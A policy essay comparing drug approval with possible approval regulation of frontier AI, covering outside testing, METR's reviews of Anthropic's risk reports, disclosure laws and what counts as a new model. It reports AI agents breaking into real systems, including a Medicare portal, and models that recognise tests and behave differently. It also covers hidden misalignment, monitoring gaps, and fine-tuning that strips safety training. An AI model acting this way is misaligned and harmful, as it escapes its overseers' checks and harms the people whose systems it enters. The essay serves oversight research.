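Even a narrow register depends on developers making definite claims. Cotra thinks they mostly do not. In her view, their statements about the risk of losing control of AI systems are too general to verify or disprove, and no company makes public claims that cover all the important questions. She would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence than audit existing claims. Unlike an investigator, a regulator could require a definite claim before considering an application.

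Government testers avoid the problem of selection by choosing the tests themselves. The two main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Both have tested models before and after release under agreements with developers. Their tests can find problems that the developer missed. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which was already on the market. An attacker who exploited them could have taken over a user's session about half the time.

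The British institute has also directly observed models misbehaving. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to an incident that the institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without its usual safeguards against cyber misuse. The institute was closer to a drug regulator's position than it would have been with only a developer's report, because it had the raw record, though it still depended on the company for the model.

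The American government has been less open about its standards. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities in August without publishing it. Keeping test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to answer them. That reason does not apply to the criteria for passing, and the FDA publishes its criteria for drugs in its guidance to sponsors.

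### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic's models several times during 2026, with very different degrees of access. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before release through the API that customers use, with a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not set an upper limit without more hard tasks. It still judged, from all the evidence, that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

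In the October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined only the company's internal version of its August report, not a model. They call the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any passage. It cut nothing, and METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

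The section under review concerns misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. It claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that the misalignment it already knew about should do little harm. It also considered it very unlikely that the company had missed severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and said that safeguards would probably stop much of any remaining harm.

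Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they put less trust in the safeguards and in the training meant to align the models. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

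Part of the difficulty may be that Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" on four weaker findings. Experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones each suggest that hidden, pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of how the company trained the current models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". Together these findings can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If two checks each miss a misaligned model 20% of the time, both will miss it 4% of the time when their misses are independent, but 20% of the time when one flaw causes both misses. One such flaw could be that models behave well whenever they recognise a test, which would make both the record of earlier models and the assessment of the current ones look clean.

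A finding that rests on a model's weak capabilities is also useful only for a short time. A regulator could accept it for the model under review but would have to start again with the next model, for which the developer would need a different kind of evidence.

On 15 October, five days before this review appeared, Anthropic announced much broader access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a team from METR would have access like an employee's because the company could not publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious users, and some was commercially sensitive.

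The first results came in November and concerned a different danger, the automation of AI research by AI. In February, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had found that Anthropic's case on this point did not adequately support its conclusion. With the new access, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but added that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by that date. An approval regulator would care a good deal that the threshold may have been crossed, even with the risk judged low.

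Readers outside the company cannot check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up other developers. This need not prevent approval regulation, since the FDA also reads trade secrets that it cannot publish. But Cotra, who worked on one of METR's investigations, wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that others can tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one.

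A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), doubts that this kind of access amounts to oversight at all, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about authority matters most for approval regulation. METR learned more in the autumn than in the spring because Anthropic decided to show it more, whereas a drug company must submit its trial data before it can sell the drug.

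### When a model recognises a test

Patients in drug trials report feeling better because they expect to, and doctors see improvement because they hope for it, so researchers conceal who is taking the real drug. The drug itself acts the same way in a trial as in ordinary use. A frontier model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and concealing information from the people involved would not prevent this.

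In a precedent from outside medicine, Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but a similar pattern can arise in AI models through training without anyone intending it.

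Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance, though less well than people could. Recognition matters if it changes how a model behaves. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test in 2025, the model behaved worse in some cases.

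The problem persists in newer models. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and asked for deeper study of evaluation awareness. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Cotra raises a related worry that the scores companies report on alignment tests may show only that training has taught the models to do well on such tests.

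Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect when it is being tested. If a tester runs 1,000 independent tests and sees no harmful act, the usual rule of thumb is that the true rate of harmful acts is below 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. But if the model detects 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 100 are informative, and the limit rises to 3 in 100. If it detects all of them and always behaves well, the tests set no limit. The tester cannot tell these cases apart from the results, since all three produce 1,000 clean tests.

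A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In these cases, believing they were in a test made the models behave worse. A regulator therefore cannot assume that test results always make a model look safer than it is, and correcting for the error would require knowing what the model believed about its situation.

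Testers can make evaluations more realistic, for instance by building them from records of ordinary use, and they can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour after release. Volkswagen's case suggests that this comparison is worth making even when the official test looks sound. But it comes too late for a regulator that must decide before release, unless the developer has already used the model internally and lets the regulator see the records.

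### Incidents that came to light late

Records of real use help only if somebody reads them in time. In the early morning of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was running inside the company without the usual public safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

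Information Age has reconstructed what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament:

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
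| 11 September | Government staff find the email in a daily sweep | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). Reluctance or slowness to tell was only one of three causes of the delay. OpenAI apparently did not know for almost eight weeks, and then knew for four weeks before it wrote. The warning then took nine days to move up through the Australian government, which had given companies nothing better than a public inbox for such messages.

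Anthropic had a similar gap in its knowledge. It disclosed three of its four incidents on 30 July, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. The search missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while assembling files for METR. They included the fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic found this incident because METR had requested records, before METR had examined any of them.

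According to one reader's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's August report also disclosed that a classifier, an automatic filter meant to catch dangerous requests, had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. The gap affected protection against known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz (2026), in another commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing much that it could have kept quiet, presuming that it has not left out the worst. Readers of a voluntary report cannot check that presumption.

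During a trial, drug sponsors must tell the FDA about a serious and unexpected suspected reaction within 15 days of establishing that it qualifies, or within seven if it was fatal or life-threatening. A 15-day limit running from 12 August would have required the Medicare warning by 27 August, about two weeks earlier than it came. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the 15 days start only when the firm finds out. Drug law addresses that gap by requiring sponsors to monitor patients during the trial, and the nearest equivalent for AI would be a duty to search the logs.

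### What the law makes developers disclose

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require some disclosure from frontier developers, but none of these laws requires a submission equivalent to a US drug application.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details but must explain why. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their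 assessments of risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The definition is narrow, covering cases such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. Based on the facts OpenAI has given, the Medicare breach appears to fall outside this definition.

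New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and largely follows California's law, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations used in training. The Commission may therefore hear about a model before its training ends. The developer must evaluate such models, reduce serious risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. It gives deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting incidents, depending on the harm, and asks signatories to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model around the time of its release.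 Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough, access to the model to test it.

That last power is the closest thing in current law to an FDA inspection. The EU also comes closest to ensuring that regulators know when a model is being developed. But neither the EU nor the two states require developers to file a test plan before testing begins or to submit every result, and all three let developers release a model without waiting for a regulator's approval.

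Disclosure of a framework also leaves the company free to decide what the framework demands. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has complained that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployment. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended this as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin and Amodei may both be right, because a company that can't predict what its next model will do has good reason to avoid rigid promises, but a regulator has little to enforce if it can see only flexible ones.

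### Logs and copies

A good reply to much of this is that frontier AI could become more observable than medicine has ever been. A developer can record everything a model reads and writes, whereas a trial patient goes home after each appointment and may forget to take the pills. The developer can also copy the model exactly. A regulator with a copy could run the same test a thousand times, change one detail and run it again, or check whether the developer's results replicate. In a drug trial, a patient cannot receive both the drug and the placebo at the same time.

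An AI developer can search back through its transcripts, whereas no drug regulator could reopen every consultation in a trial. After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search from 141,000 transcripts to about 481 million. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

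The first search also used logs, though, and missed an incident because the company was wrong about which transcripts mattered. Finding four known cases again is also a modest test of the second search, because a method that catches only 70% of such incidents would find all four about a quarter of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. A Claude model did most of the reading, and if models in the same family tend to miss the same things, the reviewer may overlook what the agent did. A regulator could reduce that risk by using a different developer's model or by having people check a random sample.

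Logs help most with the raw results, where an AI regulator with full access could plausibly do better than the FDA. They would also help the regulator learn which tests a developer ran, but only if the developer cannot delete entries or run tests outside the logged system. This is a serious limitation, because an unrecorded evaluation may need only a copy of the weights and some spare chips.

Having a copy of the model is less helpful for judging whether tests predict behaviour in use. If the model can detect a test, it may behave differently than it would in use, and repeating the test does not fix this. Copies can also be stolen, so it might be better for a regulator to test the model on the developer's premises. Either way, the results hold only for the version tested.

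## Identifying the regulated product and the responsible firm

If test results hold only for the version tested, the regulator must decide what counts as a new version and know which firm is responsible for each one. These questions are rarely difficult in drug law, mainly because a molecule has a fixed chemical structure.

### Why a molecule is easy to regulate

A chemist can write down the structure of aspirin and check any batch against it. The tablets sold in a pharmacy contain the same compound as those tested in the trial. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that once a drug has shipped, nothing the firm does will normally make it riskier, whereas a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe financial product risky.

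A different molecule needs new evidence, even if the difference is small. The heartburn drug Prilosec is a mixture of two mirror-image forms of one molecule. To sell one of those forms alone, as Nexium, AstraZeneca had to file a new application with new trials. The FDA approved Nexium in 2001. When a firm changes how it manufactures an approved drug, the FDA's requirements depend on how significant the change is. The firm must wait for consent before a major change, can make a moderate one after giving notice, and lists minor ones in an annual report.

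A single sponsor is responsible for each drug. Contractors may run the trials and make the tablets, but the sponsor holds the approval. If the sponsor sells the rights to the drug to another company, the duties pass to the buyer.

Biological drugs, which living cells produce, have large molecules that are hard to describe completely, so regulators look closely at the manufacturing process as well as the product. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia treatment sold outside the United States, replaced one stabilising ingredient with another. Over the next few years more than 100 patients developed antibodies that shut down their production of red blood cells. The active protein was the same, and researchers argued for years about the cause. A frontier model resembles Eprex more than aspirin, because its developer can specify the file of weights exactly but cannot tell from the file how a small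 change will affect the model's behaviour.

### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical devices change more often than drugs, especially if they contain software. A manufacturer normally has to make a new submission for each significant change to a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes together with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact.

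Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and wants to retrain it every three months on scans from new hospitals. Its plan could say that retraining may alter the weights but not the condition the software looks for. The plan could also specify a fixed set of test scans and require each new version to miss no more strokes on them than the last. It would have to consider whether retraining might improve results on new scanners but worsen them on old ones. If a version passes, the company can release it without going back to the agency, but it needs a new submission if it wants the software to look for tumours too.

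A developer could write a similar plan for updating a filter that blocks requests about biological weapons, because the filter has one job and can be tested with a fixed set of requests. Retraining that gives a model new abilities is much harder to plan for, since nobody can list those abilities beforehand. The FDA faces a version of this problem with medical devices built on generative AI, and has asked for comments on how to regulate them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urged the agency to test these devices on defined clinical tasks, not on general competence, but that advice is less useful for a general-purpose model.

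### What the regulator could approve

The narrowest candidate for the regulated product is the trained weights. A regulator could identify them with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one number does. This would be more exact than any description of a molecule, but a hash doesn't reliably track how the model behaves. Developers often round a model's weights to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash but may barely affect behaviour. A change to the model's standing instructions may affect behaviour a great deal without changing the hash. Approving weights does make sense where the danger is that someone will steal or publish them, because anyone who obtains them gets the model's abilities without the developer's filters.

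A broader unit is the model together with its safeguards, instructions and tools. This is closer to what a customer uses, and testing it would show whether the filters work, but not what happens after someone removes them. European law is stricter in deciding which models carry extra duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer cannot avoid that classification by arguing that its safeguards make a powerful model safe. The safeguards count only later, as part of how the developer manages the risk.

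The regulator could instead approve a service, such as a chatbot or a programming assistant. Approval would then also cover customer checks, monitoring and the software that sends each request to one of several models. However, a service can keep its name while every model behind it changes, and a model that only the company's staff use may not belong to any service. The Commission covers some of these internal models by treating a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product or service for others.

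Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, although doctors may prescribe it for others. Approving AI by use would let the regulator test a medical adviser for medical harms and a recruitment tool for unfair hiring. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, distinguishes regulating applications, which he considers broadly feasible and already under way, from regulating frontier development. But a general model has no single intended use, and the AI Now Institute observes that its maker is much less likely than a drug company to make specific, testable claims.

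Rules about use can also apply very broadly. Ball and Ramakrishnan examined HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems affecting access to jobs, loans and other services. On their reading, a small business might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Yet rules about use would not cover a model that deceived its developer during training, before it had any users.

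The widest unit of regulation is the developer as a whole. Regulating the developer would cover security, staff vetting, internal deployment and every model the company holds, but it would provide less evidence about whether a particular release is safe.

### Hard cases

The choice of unit decides whether a change creates a new product:

| Change | New weights? | New model with safeguards and tools? | New service? | New use? | Who would answer |
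|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, new tools | No | Yes | Yes, if customers get the tools | Only for a new purpose | Whoever connected the tools |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model | Yes | Yes | Only if someone sells access | Only for a new purpose | The modifier, if the regulator can find it |
| Smaller model trained on a larger one's outputs | Yes | Yes | Only if someone sells access | Only for a new purpose | Whoever trained the smaller model |
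| Many cooperating agents | No | Yes | Yes, if sold together | Only for a new purpose | Unclear if several firms supply the parts |
| Weekly update to a filter | No | Yes | Strictly, yes | No | The developer |

If the regulator supervises developers instead, it doesn't have to classify each of these changes. But the firms that fine-tune open models or train small copies may be too small for the regulator to supervise.

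New tools can make a model more dangerous. A model that can only write text may describe a cyberattack, but the same model with internet access and a way to run programs may carry it out. If the developer adds the tools, it is clearly responsible for the result. If a customer connects the model to the customer's own software, the developer may not know what that software does. A regulator could approve the model for a stated class of tools and require the developer to enforce that limit on its customers, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can ignore the limit.

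Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on a smaller set of examples, is a more serious case of the same problem. In 2023 researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model with less than $200 of computing. If the regulated product includes the weights, the altered model would be a new product. But a regulator could hardly review every such model, since thousands of people alter open models for harmless reasons.

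The European Commission considers a modifier to be the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means about 3.3 × 10²⁵. On the chips described earlier, at a rental price of $2 an hour each, the modification would cost about $46 million. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the most powerful class of models, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or $4.6 million.

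The Commission admits that few modifications may currently reach this level. It justifies the level by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of changes that large. This implies that the provider should foresee smaller changes, and the removal of safeguards is among the easiest to foresee. But the indicator measures only how much computation a modification uses, and making a model dangerous can take very little. It also handles a series of changes poorly. Five firms could each add a tenth of the original computation, one after another, without any of them reaching the threshold.

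The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier that does cross the threshold has to document only the modification. An approval regulator would also have to assess the original model, because whether an added ability is dangerous depends on what the model could already do.

The Commission's non-binding guidelines also help identify who is responsible for a model. If a developer uploads its model to a repository, the provider is still the developer, not the repository. If customers fine-tune a model through the developer's own system, control of the weights may be an important factor, which would usually favor treating the developer as the provider. A consortium's provider is usually its coordinator. The guidelines identify a responsible party for most commercial releases, but they help little when an anonymous person alters a model and passes it on.

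Distillation trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, producing a separate model with its own weights. If the original provider makes the smaller model, the Commission still regards it as part of the original model's lifecycle. A version of New York's RAISE bill that the State Senate published in 2025 counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too. The smaller model should need its own tests for approval, because the larger model's dossier would be better evidence of the smaller one's dangers than of its safety. It may have learned hazardous skills without the refusals or filters that made the larger model acceptable, especially if a rival trained it without permission.

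Agents that each passed their tests may still be dangerous when they work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous, non-public data about biological threats, and the other is weaker but has some of that data. Each might look acceptable alone, but letting them work together would be dangerous. If one company runs both models, it can test the combination and answer for it. But a customer might combine models from two companies, neither of which has seen the other's dossier. The customer then seems like the natural party to hold responsible, though it probably knows the least about either model.

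### How updates use up an approval

The risk from filter updates accumulates, even if a single update seems the least serious of these cases. In the earlier example, a product that passes one observed test has a 0.82 chance of being safe, and the required chance is 0.8. Suppose the developer then updates the safeguards every week, and each update has an independent 2% chance of making a safe product dangerous and no chance of making a dangerous one safe. After *n* updates, the probability of safety is 0.82 × 0.98ⁿ.

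After the first update, the regulator's confidence is 0.80, which is still just enough. After the second it is 0.79, which is not. After 20 updates, in less than five months, it is about 0.55, barely above the 0.5 the regulator started with before any testing. If each update counted as a minor change that needed no review, the approval would lose nearly all its value without anyone breaking a rule.

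More testing helps. If the regulator required two passes at the start, which give a probability of 0.95, and another pass every eight weeks, the probability would stay above 0.8 as long as the product kept passing. But a safe product fails this test one time in ten, so nearly half of all safe products would fail at least one of the six repeat tests in a year. The regulator would need a way to investigate a failure before it shut down a service that millions of people relied on.

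An approved plan for changes could do better by making each update less risky. If checks under the plan cut each update's chance of harm from 2% to 0.1%, twenty updates would lower the regulator's confidence about as much as one did before.

The example also overstates the risk from updates, because developers often make them to repair faults. If each update also had a 5% chance of making a dangerous product safe, the probability that the product is safe after 20 updates would be 0.74 instead of 0.55. When that probability is at the 0.8 threshold, an update avoids lowering it only if the update is at least four times as likely to make a dangerous product safe as to make a safe one dangerous. A regulator would have to estimate both rates from the developer's past updates rather than assume that an update is safe because the developer calls it a safety update.

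The European Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run until the end of its use, even if its own provider changes it in between. The Commission therefore doesn't have to decide whether each update creates a new product. This works for European law because the provider must keep assessing risks and updating its documents throughout. An approval that lasted as long would cover future versions that nobody had tested.

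### Legal thresholds

Most existing laws first ask whether a model or developer is large enough to matter:

| Law or proposal | Status | Main threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | Over 10²³ operations, with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission |
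| California's SB 53 | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Largely the same as California's |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted | Largely the same as California's |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Proposed | Over 10²⁶ operations, with tiers by revenue and spending |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulated in October 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations |
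| Executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary scheme | Cyber ability on a classified benchmark |

The European compute thresholds have exceptions. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations does not count as general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. A developer whose model passes 10²⁵ can try to show that it is not among the most capable. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its abilities or impact are comparable.

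The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the American state laws with a federal draft, found that the state laws have similar main definitions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has joined California and New York in enacting a law. California's definition, which CounselStack reproduces, counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications as well as for the original training run. This stops a developer from splitting one large run into several small ones to fall outside the definition. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a start-up that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model must count the original computation. If it must, a few hundred dollars of work could make it a frontier developer.

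A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. One projection quoted on JD Supra, a legal news site, is that around 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. California therefore requires a yearly review of its definitions. The lower figure in Anthropic's draft would cover smaller companies sooner. David Sacks, a technology investor, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His objection has some merit, because 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

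Thresholds based on money protect small firms more directly. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI research spending. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Because a firm must meet both tests, a laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money but had no revenue would not count as a large developer. Such a laboratory might deploy its models only internally, where regulators already have the least visibility.

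A threshold based on tested capability is closer to the actual concern. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the June 2026 executive order required the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to set a threshold using a classified benchmark of cyber abilities. But someone must test a model before anyone knows whether the rules cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous ability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it. Compulsory screening tests could weaken that incentive, but the regulator would still need a simpler criterion, such as computation or spending, to decide who must take them.

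### More computation at the time of use

Training computation appealed to regulators partly because a large run is hard to hide. They could also use it to predict roughly what kind of advance a run would produce, and so prepare for the model before it existed (Caputo, 2025).

Ball and Ramakrishnan trace the weakening of this approach to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The same model does better on many tasks when it uses more time and computing power to answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming, although its training almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Other leading developers soon adopted the method.

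Suppose, for example, that a model finds a working way into a computer system in 30% of attempts, and that a program can check whether each attempt succeeded. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The weights and the training computation are the same, but the user has paid for ten attempts instead of one. A regulator that tested single attempts would have approved something much weaker than what the user can run.

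The dossier for such a model would therefore have to state how much computing power each test allowed. The regulator could then approve the model up to that limit. A developer can enforce the limit on its own servers, but it cannot enforce any limit on an open-weight model. A limit on each request would also not stop a customer from making many requests or running many agents in parallel.

Even the amount of computation used to train a model is becoming harder to calculate. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation another model used to write the training data, or a failed run that the developer restarted from an earlier point. If a model keeps learning while customers use it, every conversation might count as training. Legislators can settle these questions, but the rules may differ between states, and a developer near the threshold has a strong incentive to choose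 the method that gives the lower figure. A very large training run is still a good reason for a regulator to examine a model, but a figure below the threshold is no longer good evidence that a model needs no approval.

### Regulating the developer instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should attach mainly to large developers. As an illustration, they suggest covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general-purpose AI research and development. Corporate spending changes more slowly than model design, and legislators without technical training can understand it.

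They also point to risks that a review of a single model would miss. A developer may guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. An employee may sabotage the safety systems. A company may use a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk then depends partly on the company's other models and its staff.

Their most useful proposal addresses what counts as a new model. A covered company would report regularly on dangerous abilities or tendencies in anything it was training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would also have to disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new system would make no legal difference. This removes an easy way to evade the rules, since developers choose their own version names.

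But this scheme is about disclosure, and approval needs something more definite, because a regulator that can refuse a release must be able to tell the company what it may not release. Somebody must also decide which gains are "substantial". The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum examined has the same difficulty. It would require a new public report when a developer deploys a substantially modified model, and leave the Commerce Department to write rules on which modifications count.

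A company might try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with similar tricks in banking and labour law, and *California SB 53* (2025) already combines the revenue of companies under common control. Small developers are a more serious problem. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for billion-dollar companies will miss many of the firms whose models have those abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer beyond strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

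Supervising a company also does not guarantee that anyone requires it to be safe. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Lawfare describes one alternative, a government-supervised self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it.

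Drug regulators assess both the product and the firm that makes it. The FDA reviews trials and inspects factories, and it can refuse to approve a drug that worked in patients if the factory does not meet manufacturing standards. An AI regulator with both powers could refuse to approve a model that had passed its tests if the developer could not keep the weights secure or control updates to the model.

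## Identifying harms: what a trial of an AI model would measure

Once a regulator knows which model it is reviewing and who is responsible for that model, it must decide what the tests should measure. Drug regulators have agreed on rules for this through the ICH, a body in which American, European and Japanese regulators settle common standards with the drug industry. The ICH's *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998) covers the choice of endpoints, the patients to study and the error rates to accept.

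### How a drug trial measures benefit and harm

For the blood pressure pill, the endpoint might be the fall in pressure after 12 weeks, and the population might be adults with moderately high pressure. By convention, the sponsor accepts a 5% chance of declaring a useless drug effective and a 10% to 20% chance of missing a useful one. These choices determine the size of the trial. If the change in pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the sponsor wants a 90% chance of detecting an average benefit of 5 points, the trial needs about 190 patients on the drug and 190 on a placebo.

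Harms are usually rarer than benefits, so detecting them takes more patients. For drugs that people take for years to treat non-life-threatening conditions, *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (ICH, 1995) recommends giving the drug to about 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The ICH does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

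Severe liver injury is usually rarer than that. Yet according to the FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), it had been the most common single reason for withdrawing drugs on safety grounds for 50 years. Most of the drugs withdrawn for liver injury had caused death or a liver transplant in at most 1 patient in 10,000. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of including no such case.

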